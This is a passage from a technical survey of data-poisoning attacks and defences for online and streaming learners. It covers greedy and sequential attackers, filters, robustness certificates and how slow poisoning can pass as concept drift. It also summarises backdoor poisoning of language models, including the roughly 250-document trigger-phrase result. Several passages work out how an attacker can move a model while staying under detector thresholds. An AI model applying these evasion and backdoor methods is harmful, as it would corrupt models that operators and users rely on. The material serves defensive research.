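For λ = 10 and η = 0.01, the one-step attacker's value is 0.091, a tenth of the best value, 0.909. Its long-run cost per step is 8.27, compared with 10 for no attack and 0.909 for the best attack, so it achieves 19% of the possible reduction. In the clustering test by Zhang and colleagues, with the same λ and η, the figure was 11%.

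This attacker stops early because it counts only a push's effect on the next step, ηu, rather than its total effect, u. Multiplying the next step's harm by 1/η corrects this. The condition becomes u = λ(1 − θ′), and the model settles at exactly the optimum, λ/(1+λ) = 0.909. With a discount factor of 0.99, the right multiplier is about 50 instead of 100.

Margiotta and colleagues include such a multiplier. For a linear learner with D inputs, they derive a value of D/η, which is also roughly the number of steps over which the learner forgets. For other learners, they tune it by simulating the attack on past data. Their greedy attacker therefore accounts for the long run when setting the multiplier and is short-sighted only when choosing each change. The greedy attacker of Zhang and colleagues gives the next step no extra weight.

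With a single multiplier, the greedy attacker reaches the right long-run level but pushes too hard at first. Starting from a clean model with η = 0.01, the weighted greedy attacker's first push is 9.1, while the best policy's is 3.0. Margiotta and colleagues likewise found that greedy changes were usually larger than clairvoyant ones. They compared costs over only the last 1,000 of the 100,000 batches, so a wasteful start had little effect on their comparison.

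The correction does not work for every greedy method. In a final-model attack, the value of a push depends on how many steps remain, so the multiplier would have to change over time. In the minimum-time problem, the greedy teacher has no penalty on effort, so a multiplier on the distance from the target would not change its choices.

### What watching the learner adds, and what it exposes

The schedule of the efficient final-model attack on the averaging learner depends only on η, δ and the time of the last step, so the attacker could write it down before the stream begins. The saving over a one-shot attack comes from timing.

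Observing the data stream makes an attack more precise. A fixed schedule moves the model by δ from where it would have been without the attack, which varies with a standard deviation of 0.07σ. An attacker who sees each point before altering it can instead move the model to an exact value. This adds at least about 4.5σ² to the expected cost, whereas an attacker who knew all the points in advance would add only 1σ². Both increases are small compared with the base cost of 199σ² for a shift of one standard deviation of the data. Observation helps more when the attacker is unsure of the update rule, or when the learner is nonlinear and small errors build up.

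Acting repeatedly also lets the attacker keep each change small, which helps if the learner limits the size of its updates. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* tests this in simulated federated learning, where the attacker alters gradients instead of data. Without a limit, a single large malicious update cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83% to 10%, no better than guessing. When the learner capped the length of each update at 1, the single update had no visible effect, but a thousand small ones followed by a clean batch still reduced accuracy to between 62% and 74%, depending on their strength. Four anomaly detectors also scored the altered images from the online version of the attack as more normal than those from an ordinary poisoning attack.

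However, the sequential attack's changes are either concentrated in time or continue for as long as the attack does. The sum of squared changes also measures visibility. If the clean data are normal and the defender knows what schedule to look for, the best test statistic moves by √(Σu²)/σ standard errors. This is 14δ/σ for the final-model attack and 32δ/σ for the one-shot attack on 1,000 points, so the sequential attack is less visible for the same shift. But the averaging learner is also noisier, and an attack that moves either model by two of that model's standard deviations moves the best test statistic by exactly two standard errors.

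An attacker who holds the learner at the target keeps adding to the evidence of the attack. With δ = 0.2σ, the best test statistic is 2 standard errors from its clean-data mean after 100 steps and 6.3 after 1,000. A one-shot attacker leaves a fixed amount of evidence, but the defender has time to examine it before training. These figures don't show how well practical detectors would do without the attack schedule, since the clean data may be changing too.

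### Direct measurements

Few experiments fairly compare an attacker who acts during training with one who must finish beforehand, using the same dataset and budget for both. Bose and colleagues write that earlier work has shown adaptive attackers to be more powerful than one-shot attackers, citing a paper by Wang and Chaudhuri and another by Zhang and colleagues. Those papers provide weaker evidence than that, because the attacker in the first is clairvoyant and does not adapt, and the second includes no one-shot attack for comparison.

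The closest comparison is still Wang and Chaudhuri's fixed-dataset baseline, which was weaker than their own attacks. Both targeted the same online learner, so the result doesn't show whether a conventionally trained model would have been safer. Their results also suggest that attacking only the final model is easier than attacking the model throughout the stream, as we would expect if reaching a target model is easier than holding the learner there.

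The accumulative attack altered the same batch as the one-shot attack and many batches before it, so its budget was much larger. Expressing that budget as a percentage of all training data can make it look small. In the paper's example, an attacker alters every image for two passes through the data after 40 clean passes, yet poison makes up only 4.8% of everything the model has trained on.

Whole-stream attacks also take a lot of computation, which may be one reason for the lack of comparisons. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) found that existing methods were too slow for long streams with many features, or required knowing the whole clean stream. It instead tried to hold the learner near a bad target by repeating a final-model attack. The attacker controlled a random tenth of the positions in the stream and, at each one, ran the attack from the learner's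 current model towards the target. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still listed online and accumulative poisoning as future research.

The largest body of evidence on timing comes from language models, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). These attacks are one-shot, in that the attacker plants documents in the training data and the model then trains on them along with the clean ones. The attacker's aim was to create a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen phrase. About 250 documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after the phrase, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

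Shifting a plain average, by contrast, takes an amount of poisoned data proportional to the amount of clean data. A plausible reason for the difference is that clean documents almost never contain a backdoor's trigger phrase, so they do little to correct what the model has learned about it. If so, keeping a backdoor in place takes far less poisoned data than keeping a model's general accuracy down, and a sequential attacker who wants a backdoor has less to gain over a one-shot attacker.

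Souly and colleagues also varied how the poison was spread, using a 6.9-billion-parameter model and a phrase that made it switch from English to German. They poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth, and filled between 10% and 50% of each poisoned batch with poisoned examples. The total number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their arrangement. The attack needed more examples in total when the poisoned batches were very dense, perhaps because the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

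Clean training after the attack slowly weakened the backdoor over at least 1,700 steps. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poison had been mixed in, even among models that had all switched language almost every time just after the attack. Souly and colleagues compared only three ways of mixing in the poison, so they drew no conclusion about which kind makes the backdoor last longest.

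## Filters and certificates for streaming learners

A filter discards each arriving example that lies outside a feasible set. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri study how well a filter defends against an attacker who knows exactly which examples it accepts. They ask whether this attacker can drive the learner to a target model quickly, cannot do so at all, or falls somewhere between these extremes.

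Their learner is a linear classifier with logistic loss and no penalty on large weights. In the final-model version, the attacker knows the whole clean stream and may insert up to K examples anywhere in it. The attack succeeds if the final model is within distance ε of the target w*.

### Four filters

All four filters require ‖x‖ ≤ R, and three add another condition. Below, μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positive and negative examples in a clean sample, μ_y is the average for label y, and τ is a threshold.

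| Filter | Further condition on (x, y) |
|---|---|
| Norm bound | None |
| Labelling oracle | y = g(x), the label an annotator gives to x |
| Distance to centroid | ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ τ |
| Slab | −τ ≤ (μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y) ≤ τ |

The slab filter also measures how far an example is from the centre of its class, but only along the line that joins the two centres.

As in the minimum-time problem, flipping the signs of both x and y leaves the update unchanged, so we can replace every negative example with its positive twin and work with a "folded" feasible set in which every label is +1. The update is then

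w ← w + ηx / (1 + e^(w·x))

so each accepted example moves the model in the direction of x.

If the folded set contains a short line segment from the origin, pointing in the direction from the clean model to the target, the attacker can wait for the clean stream to end and then insert points of the form x = γ(w* − w), with a suitable γ. Each point moves the model straight towards the target and removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so the number of points needed grows only with log(1/ε).

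A norm bound never stops this attack, because a ball of radius R around the origin contains a segment in every direction. If the model starts at a distance D from the target and R is small, halving the distance takes roughly 1.4D/(ηR) points. With D = 2, R = 1 and η = 0.01, that is about 280 points, and each further halving takes about the same number. A smaller R slows the attack but also discards clean examples.

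Suppose the folded set fits inside a convex region, and no point of the region lies in the direction from the learner's starting model to the target. Then the attacker cannot reach the target, however many points it inserts. The model's total movement is a sum of accepted x's with positive weights, so it points in the same direction as a weighted average of those x's. The region contains that average because it is convex, so the total movement cannot point at the target. Honest examples don't help the attacker either, since they have passed the same filter.

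### Why one direction can be enough

A made-up example shows why the slab filter has an advantage. Suppose the data have 100 features, each with noise of standard deviation 0.3. The class centres are at +1 and −1 on the first feature and at zero on the rest. After folding, both classes are centred at 1 on the first feature.

The distance-to-centroid filter allows a quick attack whenever τ > 1, because its feasible set then contains the origin. Setting τ below 1 would reject practically all clean examples, which typically lie 0.3 × √100 = 3 from their centre. A slab extending 0.5 to either side of the centre keeps about 90% of the clean data, and every folded example it accepts has a first feature between 0.5 and 1.5. Every update therefore raises the first weight, even under attack.

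The attacker can still push the model in directions this slab doesn't restrict. An example with 0.5 on the first feature, 3 on the second and zero elsewhere passes the slab, and its norm is no larger than that of a typical clean example. It moves the second weight six times as far as the first. The impossibility result covers targets that lie in a blocked direction, so the attacker may still be able to reach other harmful models.

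With a labelling oracle, the outcome depends on the annotator. If the labels follow a linear rule, g(x) = sign(v·x), an attacker cannot lower v·w but can raise it quickly.

Between the quick and impossible cases, small details of the feasible set matter a lot. One example is a model with one weight, a step size of 1, a start at 0.5 and a target of 1. If the attacker may use any positive example up to x = 10, a single point at x ≈ 1.63 reaches the target. If only x = 2.5 is allowed, the first step overshoots to 1.06 and the attacker cannot bring the weight back down. If only x = 10 is allowed, the model already classifies it confidently, so the weight barely moves. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri show that this attack takes at least 8 points, and at least 551 if only x = 20 is allowed. These lower bounds are loose. Following the updates until they reach the target gives more than 200 points for x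 = 10 and more than a million for x = 20.

### How quickly clean data undo the damage

In a whole-stream attack, the attacker also has to keep offsetting what the learner gains from clean data. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri give two contrasting examples. In both, the learner starts at zero with a step size of 1 and a norm bound of 1, and the attacker may insert one point for every ten clean ones.

In the first example, x is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. The model is right whenever its single weight is positive. One bad point can push a positive weight no lower than −½, and from there one clean example always makes it positive again. Each inserted point causes at most one error, so the attacker can make the model misclassify at most 10% of the clean examples.

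The second example has 10,000 features. Each clean example has a 1 or −1 on one random feature and zeros elsewhere, and its label is the sign of that entry, so it corrects only one weight. The attacker's point has −1/√1000 on 1,000 features whose weights are not yet negative, which gives it a length of 1. It lowers the sum of those weights by at least 15.8, while ten clean examples raise the sum of all the weights by at most about 5.2. With probability above 0.99, the learner gets at least half of the first million clean examples wrong.

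A tighter norm bound would be useless here, since any R below 1 would block all the clean data and leave only the attacker's points to influence the model. A slab filter with the true class centres would stop this particular attack, because every clean example would score exactly zero and the attacker's points would have nonzero scores.

### Tests on four datasets

The experiments used four datasets: breast cancer records (9 features), IMDB film reviews (100 features), images of handwritten 1s and 7s (784 features), and images of bags and sandals (784 features). In the tests of attacks on the final model, the attacker added 80 to 200 points at the end of the stream and aimed for the exact reverse of the clean model. The three attacks designed for online learners worked well against loose filters. A one-shot attack adapted from work on fixed datasets was ineffective, even with the best of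 about a hundred orderings of its points.

The norm bound was the weakest filter. The slab filter could make the target unreachable while keeping 70 to 80% of the clean examples. The theory did not predict every boundary correctly. Some tight filters stopped attacks that, according to the theory, could succeed quickly. A small feasible set makes each point less effective, so the attacker ran out of points. When the experimenters raised the step size to 1, attacks succeeded against these filters too.

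In the whole-stream tests, the slab filter did best on all four datasets, and it kept errors low even when the attacker's share of the stream rose from a tenth to a fifth. For all the filters, errors were usually lowest at a threshold that kept 70% or 90% of the clean data, because stricter thresholds slowed learning and looser ones let the attacker move the model too fast. The breast cancer task was the hardest to poison and the film reviews were the easiest. Against weak filters on the reviews, the attacker caused more errors than the number of points it inserted, as in the 10,000-feature example.

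Two features of these tests favour the slab filter. The attacker's target, a reversed model, lies almost directly in the direction that the slab blocks, so an attacker with a different target might do better. The experimenters also computed the class centres from 100 to 5,000 clean examples that the attacker could not touch. On a live stream, such a sample goes out of date, and re-estimating the centres from new data gives the attacker a way to move them. These filters check examples one at a time, so detecting a long run of individually acceptable points requires a detector that tracks the stream over time.

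Van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, analyse a filter that discards examples with extreme gradients. They measure regret only on the uncorrupted rounds, so fitting the attacker's data does not reduce a learner's regret. If the attacker corrupts k rounds, the filter adds regret proportional to k, and they prove that no method can avoid this in general. The guarantee is useful only if k grows more slowly than the length of the stream. An attacker who corrupts a steady 1% of rounds can keep the average regret per round from falling to zero.

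### A limit on every adaptive attack

A certificate is a proven upper limit on the harm that any attack within given rules can do. Bose and colleagues derive one for adaptive attackers. As before, the attacker controls each arriving point with a fixed probability α, must stay within a feasible set, and tries to maximize the long-run average of harm(θ).

The attacker's problem is a Markov decision process in which the model θ is the state and the attacker's point z is the action. We can search over the long-run frequencies of each pair (θ, z) instead of over policies. The average harm is linear in these frequencies, and so is the one constraint that links them. That constraint requires the distribution of models to be the same before and after an update. The problem is therefore a linear program, with infinitely many unknowns because θ is continuous.

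Solving it directly is rarely possible, but every linear program has a dual that limits its value. Choose any function λ(θ) (unrelated to the weight λ used earlier). Then no adaptive attacker can achieve an average harm above

the maximum over θ and z of { harm(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) }

where θ′ is the model after the next update. To see why, add up the changes in λ over a long stream. All the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves only the difference between the last value and the first, and in the long run this averages out to zero. Including λ in the braces therefore doesn't change their average, which is still the average harm, and an average cannot exceed a maximum.

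Every choice of λ gives a valid limit, but most give a loose one. With λ = 0, the limit is the harm done by the worst possible model. A good λ is higher for models that let the attacker do more harm later. Under mild technical conditions, the best λ makes the limit exact.

### The certificate for the averaging learner

Take the averaging learner with η = 0.01, and clean data with mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker controls 5% of the points and must keep each between −3 and 3, and the harm is the squared error θ². With λ(θ) = Aθ², the expression in braces becomes

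θ² − Aη(2−η)θ² + 2Aη(1−η)αθz + Aη²(αz² + 1 − α)

If A is below about 50, this grows without limit as θ grows, so the certificate is useless. For each larger A, we can find the maximum by hand, and the maximum is smallest when A is about 84, which gives a bound of 0.0349.

| Attack | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0050 |
| Always sends z = 3 | 0.0294 |
| Sends 3 or −3, whichever has the same sign as θ | about 0.030 |
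| Certified limit for any attack | 0.0349 |

The third row is the best possible attack here, so the certificate is about 15% too high. An attacker who watches the model and adapts does only a few per cent more damage here than one who applies a constant push. A smaller step size would not eliminate the damage. As η shrinks, the last three rows all approach 0.0225, because an attacker who sends the value 3 in 5% of cases shifts the mean of the data by 0.15.

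Bose and colleagues do the same calculation in many dimensions with a quadratic λ, which turns the search for the best λ into a convex problem that standard software can solve. (The published condition on λ contains a sign slip, and as printed no λ satisfies it.)

### Tuning the learner with the certificate

To choose the learner's settings, Bose and colleagues minimise

loss on clean data + κ × certificate

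where κ sets the importance of robustness. Operators don't know the distribution of a future stream, so the method averages this sum over related datasets. To prepare a classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s, for example, they tuned it on other pairs of digits, such as 4s and 9s.

For mean estimation, they tuned the random noise that the learner adds to its own updates. They report that noise of a well-chosen shape greatly reduced the error under attack in 20 dimensions. This is hard to reconcile with their theorem. In the one-dimensional formula above, extra noise of variance n adds Aη²n to the certificate, and the general formula contains a similar term that is never negative. Noise also raises the error on clean data, so both parts of the sum are lowest with no noise.

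The case for tuning a penalty on large weights is stronger. For linear classifiers, Bose and colleagues used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), with inputs no longer than 1 and a penalty of strength σ, which keeps the length of w below 1/σ. Even with the crude choice λ = 0, the loss is then at most 1 + 1/σ, which is about 334 at the weakest penalty they tried (0.003) and 18 at the strongest (0.06). A better λ lowers this limit further. Tuning σ balances a lower limit against the accuracy lost with a strong penalty.

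Bose and colleagues tested the classifiers on three image collections, with each image reduced to 30 features and 1 to 5% of the data poisoned. They also tested a simple reward model, which scores a language model's answers for helpfulness or correctness. They compared the tuned settings with arbitrarily chosen ones, so the improvement over settings a competent engineer would pick is probably smaller than the improvement shown in their plots.

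It is unclear how tight the certificates are on real data. The simulated attacks always did less harm than the certified limit, as they must, but the results appear only as curves. The attackers flipped labels or followed the gradient of the loss without planning ahead, so a gap between the curves could mean that the certificate is loose or that the attacks are weak. The classification certificate also relies on several relaxations, each of which can only raise the limit.

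The certificate limits a long-run average, so the average could hide a short failure. It also assumes that the clean distribution stays fixed and that the attacker's turns come at random, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can send a thousand points in a row.

### Certificates for a fixed dataset

Researchers have more ways to certify a learner against one-shot poisoning. One is to split the dataset into parts, train a separate model on each and let the models vote. A poisoned example can then change only one vote, but the operators must train and run many models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) leaves the learner as it is. After each training step, it computes a region that contains every model the permitted changes could have produced, and carries this region to the next step. Errors in the region accumulate, so after many steps it can become too large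 to guarantee anything.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid this by writing the whole training run as a single optimisation problem. Solving it finds the worst possible attack and proves that none is worse. They point out that the result also covers attackers who adapt during training, which makes sense because the dataset, its order and the starting model are all fixed, so an attacker learns nothing new by watching the learner. The same assumption makes the method unsuitable for a live stream, where nobody has the clean data in advance.

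Finding exact answers takes a lot of computation. All the models were linear, and with 100 training examples the solver could prove an attack optimal within an hour only if the attack flipped five or fewer labels. For larger attacks it still gave valid limits, while earlier methods could guarantee nothing on these small datasets. Much faster exact methods may not exist. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, prove that working out how much label poisoning it takes to change one prediction is NP-hard, even for linear classifiers.

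*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) gives a guarantee for language models that developers tune in rounds on users' preferences, when an attacker controls some of the preferences in every round. To have a good chance of changing the final model, the attacker must control a number of preferences per round that grows with the square root of the number of users. If the number of users rises from ten thousand to a million, the attacker needs ten times as many preferences per round, but the share of users required falls to a tenth.

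## Telling gradual poisoning from natural change in the data

The filters and certificates described so far mostly assume that the distribution of honest data stays the same. On many live streams it changes, which researchers call concept drift. For example, spammers change their wording, listeners tire of songs, and sensors wear out. A learner that doesn't follow these changes becomes less and less accurate, so its operators want the model to adapt as the data change. A patient attacker can exploit this by poisoning the data slowly enough that the effect looks like natural drift.

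### Kinds of drift

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, classify drift by its speed. In sudden drift, the data switch from an old distribution to a new one at a single moment, as when a sensor breaks. In gradual drift, points from both distributions arrive for a while, and the share s that comes from the new one rises from 0 to 1. During the change, each point has the distribution

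(1−s) × old + s × new

In incremental drift, the data pass through intermediate stages. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution comes back, as with seasonal shopping.

The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) also separates real drift, in which the right label for a given input changes, from virtual drift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. An attacker who flips labels imitates real drift, while one who floods a spam filter with unusual but correctly labelled messages imitates virtual drift. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) explains that changes are usually unpredictable because the process that generates the data is hidden. The learner therefore has to infer them from the stream.

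### How drift detectors work

The cumulative-sum test adds up small deviations until they amount to something. It keeps one number, S, which starts at zero. When a value z arrives, the test computes

S ← max(0, S + z − m − k)

and raises an alarm if S exceeds a threshold b. Here m is the reference mean and k is an allowance for shifts too small to matter. While the data's mean stays below m + k, S tends to fall back to zero. If the mean rises above that level, S grows steadily. A second sum with the signs reversed catches downward shifts. The Page-Hinkley test applies the same idea to a classifier's accuracy. It compares a running total with the lowest value that the total has reached, which has the same effect as stopping S at zero.

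Suppose the values have a standard deviation of 1, with k = 0.5 and b = 10. A standard approximation gives the following average wait for an alarm.

| True shift in the mean | Points before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | about 140,000 |
| 0.3 | about 1,000 |
| 0.5 | about 125 |
| 1 | about 20 |

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks a classifier's error rate p and its standard error s_p, which is √(p(1−p)/n) after n predictions. It records p_min and s_min, the values of p and s_p when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s_p exceeds p_min + 2s_min, and signals drift when the sum exceeds p_min + 3s_min. If p + s_p was lowest at a 10% error rate after 1,000 predictions, DDM signals drift when p + s_p passes 12.8%. ADWIN, another common detector, compares the averages of an older and a newer part of a sliding window.

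An error-rate detector, like a regret guarantee, measures the model's performance on the data the model received. An attacker who supplies the labels can therefore keep the measured error low by changing them slowly enough for the model to keep up.

An alarm doesn't necessarily protect the learner either. In the usual setup, as Korycki and Krawczyk describe it, the system starts storing recent examples after a warning, and after a drift signal it replaces the old classifier with one trained on those examples. An attacker who supplied many of the stored examples benefits from the alarm.

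### What the detector compares the data with

In this example, the averaging learner has η = 0.01, the clean data has mean 0, and the attacker can alter every point. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the detector misses any shift in the mean of up to 0.5 and catches anything larger.

If the detector measures shifts from a fixed clean reference, the attacker can hold the data's mean at 0.5. The model then settles at 0.5, and continuing the attack doesn't move it further.

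If the detector measures shifts from the learner's current estimate, θ, the attacker can keep the data's mean at θ + 0.5. Each update moves θ, and therefore the detector's reference point, by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. After 1,000 steps θ has moved 5 units, although the detector has never measured a shift of more than 0.5.

A compromise is to compare new data with the learner's estimate from L steps earlier. To move the model by v per step, the attacker has to keep the data's mean 100v ahead of it, and the model has moved by vL in the L steps since the reference. The measured shift is therefore v(L + 100), and the attack stays hidden if v is at most 0.5/(L + 100).

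| Reference | Most the attacker can do unseen | Honest drift that raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 0.005 per step, without end | Faster than 0.005 per step |
| Estimate from 900 steps earlier | 0.0005 per step, without end | Faster than 0.0005 per step |
| Fixed clean mean | 0.5 in total | More than 0.5 in total |

The last two columns match because the detector responds the same way to both kinds of change. A trusted, fixed reference limits the attacker best, but natural drift then sets off alarms too. Operators must then decide whether to accept the new level as the reference. If they routinely accept it, an attacker can move the model 5 units by setting off ten alarms.

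A real cumulative-sum test is somewhat stricter than this idealised detector. With the settings above, an attacker who leaves the data's natural noise in place must keep the shift to about 0.3 to go undetected for 1,000 points on average. A shift of that size, measured from the current estimate, still moves the model about 3 units. The attacker could use the full 0.5 by removing the noise, but a check on the spread of the data would reveal this.

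### Slow poisoning of anomaly detectors

The oldest experiments on slow poisoning involve security systems that learn what normal activity looks like. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector that retrained every week on traffic from a backbone network. The detector used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic, treated these patterns as normal, and flagged traffic that did not fit them.

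The attacker planned to flood one route through the network, so it first sent extra traffic along that route to make the retrained detector treat large swings there as normal. After a clairvoyant attacker did this for one week, increasing traffic by 10% on average, the detector missed 38% of floods, ten times the share it had missed before.

Rubinstein and colleagues also designed a slower version called Boiling Frog. The attacker begins with a little extra traffic and adds more each week. The operators remove any traffic that the current detector flags before they retrain, but the extra traffic it misses shifts the next detector's baseline for normal traffic. This attack could raise the miss rate as high as the faster ones with far less extra traffic, but it took longer.

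They tested the slow attack on simulated traffic with no drift from week to week, because their six months of real traffic changed too much for the detector to work consistently even without an attacker. The simulation isolates the effect of the poison, but it doesn't show how well the attack would work amid natural change. Their proposed defence greatly reduced the effect of poisoning by replacing variance with a measure of spread based on medians, which a few extreme values cannot easily change.

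Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far a slow attack can shift a detector. Their detector stores the centre of the data it has accepted and flags any point more than a distance r away. In one version, each accepted point moves the centre by 1/n of the distance between them, which makes it the averaging learner with η = 1/n. The best attack places each point at the edge of the accepted region, on the side towards the target. After i such points, the centre has moved i/n radii. With n = 100 and r = 0.5, 1,000 points move it 5 units, as in the example above.

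If the detector instead gives every point equal weight, i attack points added after n training points can move the centre at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. After training on 100 points, 1,000 attack points can move the centre at most 1.2 units, and moving it 5 units would take at least 2.2 million. But such a detector soon stops adapting to natural change in the data.

The attacker is much weaker when it has to share the stream. If it supplies a share s of the points, it pulls the centre forward by s × r for every (1−s) × D that honest points pull it back, where D is the distance moved. The two forces balance at

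D = r × s/(1−s)

An attacker who controls 5% of the stream moves the centre only about 5% of a radius on average, however long the attack lasts. The honest data act as the fixed reference here, because the formula assumes that their mean does not move.

Kloft and Laskov applied the formula to real web requests and 20 types of exploit. It predicted that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get an exploit accepted, depending on the type. In a simulation with an exploit predicted to need 15.2%, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

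The formula also assumes that the detector accepts all honest points. As the centre moves, some honest points fall outside the accepted region and no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest loading a saved safe model and pausing learning when the false-alarm rate passes a limit, such as 0.5%. Honest drift also raises false alarms, so this safeguard has the same drawback as a fixed reference.

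Slow poisoning doesn't work against every detector. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. Their detector flagged whatever the network reconstructed badly. It retrained online on data from a water treatment testbed and withstood poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the dataset.

### Fake drift

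Korycki and Krawczyk studied attacks on drift detection. Fake drift can make a learner adapt when nothing has changed, or slow its response to a real change. It can also waste the time of experts who label examples, because points that seem to come from a new distribution look worth labeling.

They tested five existing detectors on 12 streams, each with at least a million points. They flipped 5 to 25% of the labels at random in one set of tests and inserted 10 to 100 false concepts in the other, each a coherent batch of 250 artificial points. As the number of false concepts grew, classifiers that relied on these detectors became less accurate than random guessing. This effect is surprisingly large, because even 100 batches make up only 2.5% of a million-point stream.

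Their own detector trains a small neural network to reconstruct recent data and monitors the reconstruction error for changes in trend. Training gives less weight to extreme or noisy examples. With this detector, accuracy did not drop sharply even when 25% of the labels were wrong. Their summary robustness score is harder to interpret, because its formula measures the fraction of performance lost, yet they treat higher scores as better.

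The attacks in these tests were random and did not respond to the detector. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift will become increasingly common in the stream, while attacks stay small and perhaps periodic. A patient attacker can violate that assumption by gradually adding more poison.

### Recent tests on models that retrain

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a drift detector that ranks new files by how much they differ from the training data. An analyst checks the top 500, which then join the training set with correct labels. The test month had about 6,200 Windows files and 4,100 Android files.

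The attacker plants a backdoor without changing any labels. They add a hidden pattern to harmless programs that the classifier trains on, then add the same pattern to malware later. The poisoned programs have to look unusual enough to enter the training set, but the final malware has to look ordinary enough to stay out of the 500 programs the analyst reviews.

On the Windows data, 100 poisoned programs were enough for 87 to 100% of the malware to fool the classifier. Fooling the drift detector as well was harder, and with some detectors based on autoencoders, adding more poison lowered the overall success rate. To reconstruct the poisoned programs, the autoencoder had to encode them differently from one another. There wasn't enough space to do this near the centre of the harmless class, so files with the pattern moved outwards. This protection depends on the size of the network. In a larger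 autoencoder trained on the Windows data, files with the pattern moved slightly closer to the harmless centre as the number of poisoned programs rose from 100 to 1,000.

*Online AutoML* shows that an alarm count may reveal little about poisoning. It ran EDDM, a relative of DDM that measures the distance between successive errors, on intrusion detectors for connected devices. For one decision-tree learner, EDDM raised 13 alarms with clean training data and 13 with 40% of the labels flipped. The counts probably match because the tree always predicted the most common class, and so made the same errors with or without the poison. Its accuracy and precision were the same in both cases, and are what a model would get by always predicting that class.

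The study also found that no alarm coincided with a flipped label. This is weak evidence, because it was true even when the attacker had flipped every label. The study's more cautious conclusion, that an alarm does not prove poisoning, is sound.

Yang and colleagues retrained their models only once, and the attacks in *Online AutoML* were random. Neither study tested an attacker who shifts the data slowly without triggering a drift detector.

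### Why the data alone cannot settle it

Rubinstein and colleagues noted that a learner cannot distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. This is strictly true when the attacker's data has exactly the same distribution as a pattern of drift that honest users could produce. A detector that uses only the stream must then raise an alarm equally often in both cases, so its detection rate for this attack equals its false-alarm rate for that drift.

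This argument is weak where it assumes that the attacker can copy an honest change exactly. An attacker who controls a small share of the stream cannot shift the whole distribution. It can still imitate the early part of a gradual drift, because poisoning a share s of the points gives the same mixture as a drift that has replaced a share s of the old distribution. Honest gradual drift eventually replaces all of the old distribution, while the attack stalls at the attacker's share. But a stall doesn't prove an attack, because an honest change that affects only a minority of users also stalls.

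Knowing what kinds of change are plausible also helps. Barboza (2026) points out in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that most definitions of drift do not identify which part of the data-generating process has changed. In the paper's simulations, drifts with different causes left distinct patterns in the data and in the model's predictions. An attacker who can change only labels may be unable to reproduce the pattern left by a failing sensor, for example, but one who controls more of the data could.

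### Evidence from outside the stream

One source of outside evidence is provenance, a record of where data came from and how they changed. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) covers cases where the rule that defines the labels undergoes a recorded change, as when a bank revises its definition of fraud. The learner can then use the record instead of waiting for statistical signs of drift. A similar change in the labels with no matching record would be suspicious, but some natural changes, such as shifts in listeners' tastes, are never recorded.

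Trusted labels, even late ones, let the reference follow honest drift without following the attacker. For the averaging learner, suppose the operators independently verify 36 recent values with a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard error of 1/6, so a model displacement of 0.5 equals three standard errors. The delay matters more than the number of verified values, because an attacker who moves the model 0.005 per step can shift it 5 units before results that take 1,000 steps arrive. A correct label also does not make an example safe, since every poisoned program in the malware tests had one.

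Comparing data from several independent sources makes an attack harder to hide. Rubinstein and colleagues assumed that their attacker would not falsify a router's traffic reports, because reports from neighbouring routers would expose the false ones. The comparison works best when a natural change should appear in every source. Some natural drift is local, such as a fault in one sensor, and looks much like an attack through a single source.

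Finally, an attacker who adapts to the model sends data that depend on the model's current state, which most honest data do not. In Kloft and Laskov's analysis, for example, the attacker places each point relative to the detector's current centre. An operator could test for this dependence by secretly switching the live model between offsets of +0.2 and −0.2 and checking whether the incoming data shift with it. Detecting the shift at three standard errors would take about 110 points at each setting if the attacker controls the whole stream, and about 45,000 if the attacker controls 5% of it. On a recommender, honest users also react to the model, so the test would be harder to interpret.

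An attacker could pass this test by following a schedule fixed in advance. But if the detector measures shifts from the offset model, the attacker could stay hidden at both settings only by keeping the data's mean 0.3 ahead of the model's usual value, instead of 0.5. That would slow the attack by 40%.

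## Attacks on forecasters and on controllers fitted to data

A forecaster predicts the next values of a series, such as prices or electricity use, from its recent values. One widely used kind is the autoregressive model, which multiplies each of the last d values by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, use this example with two lags (d = 2):

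xₜ = 0.5xₜ₋₁ − 0.6xₜ₋₂

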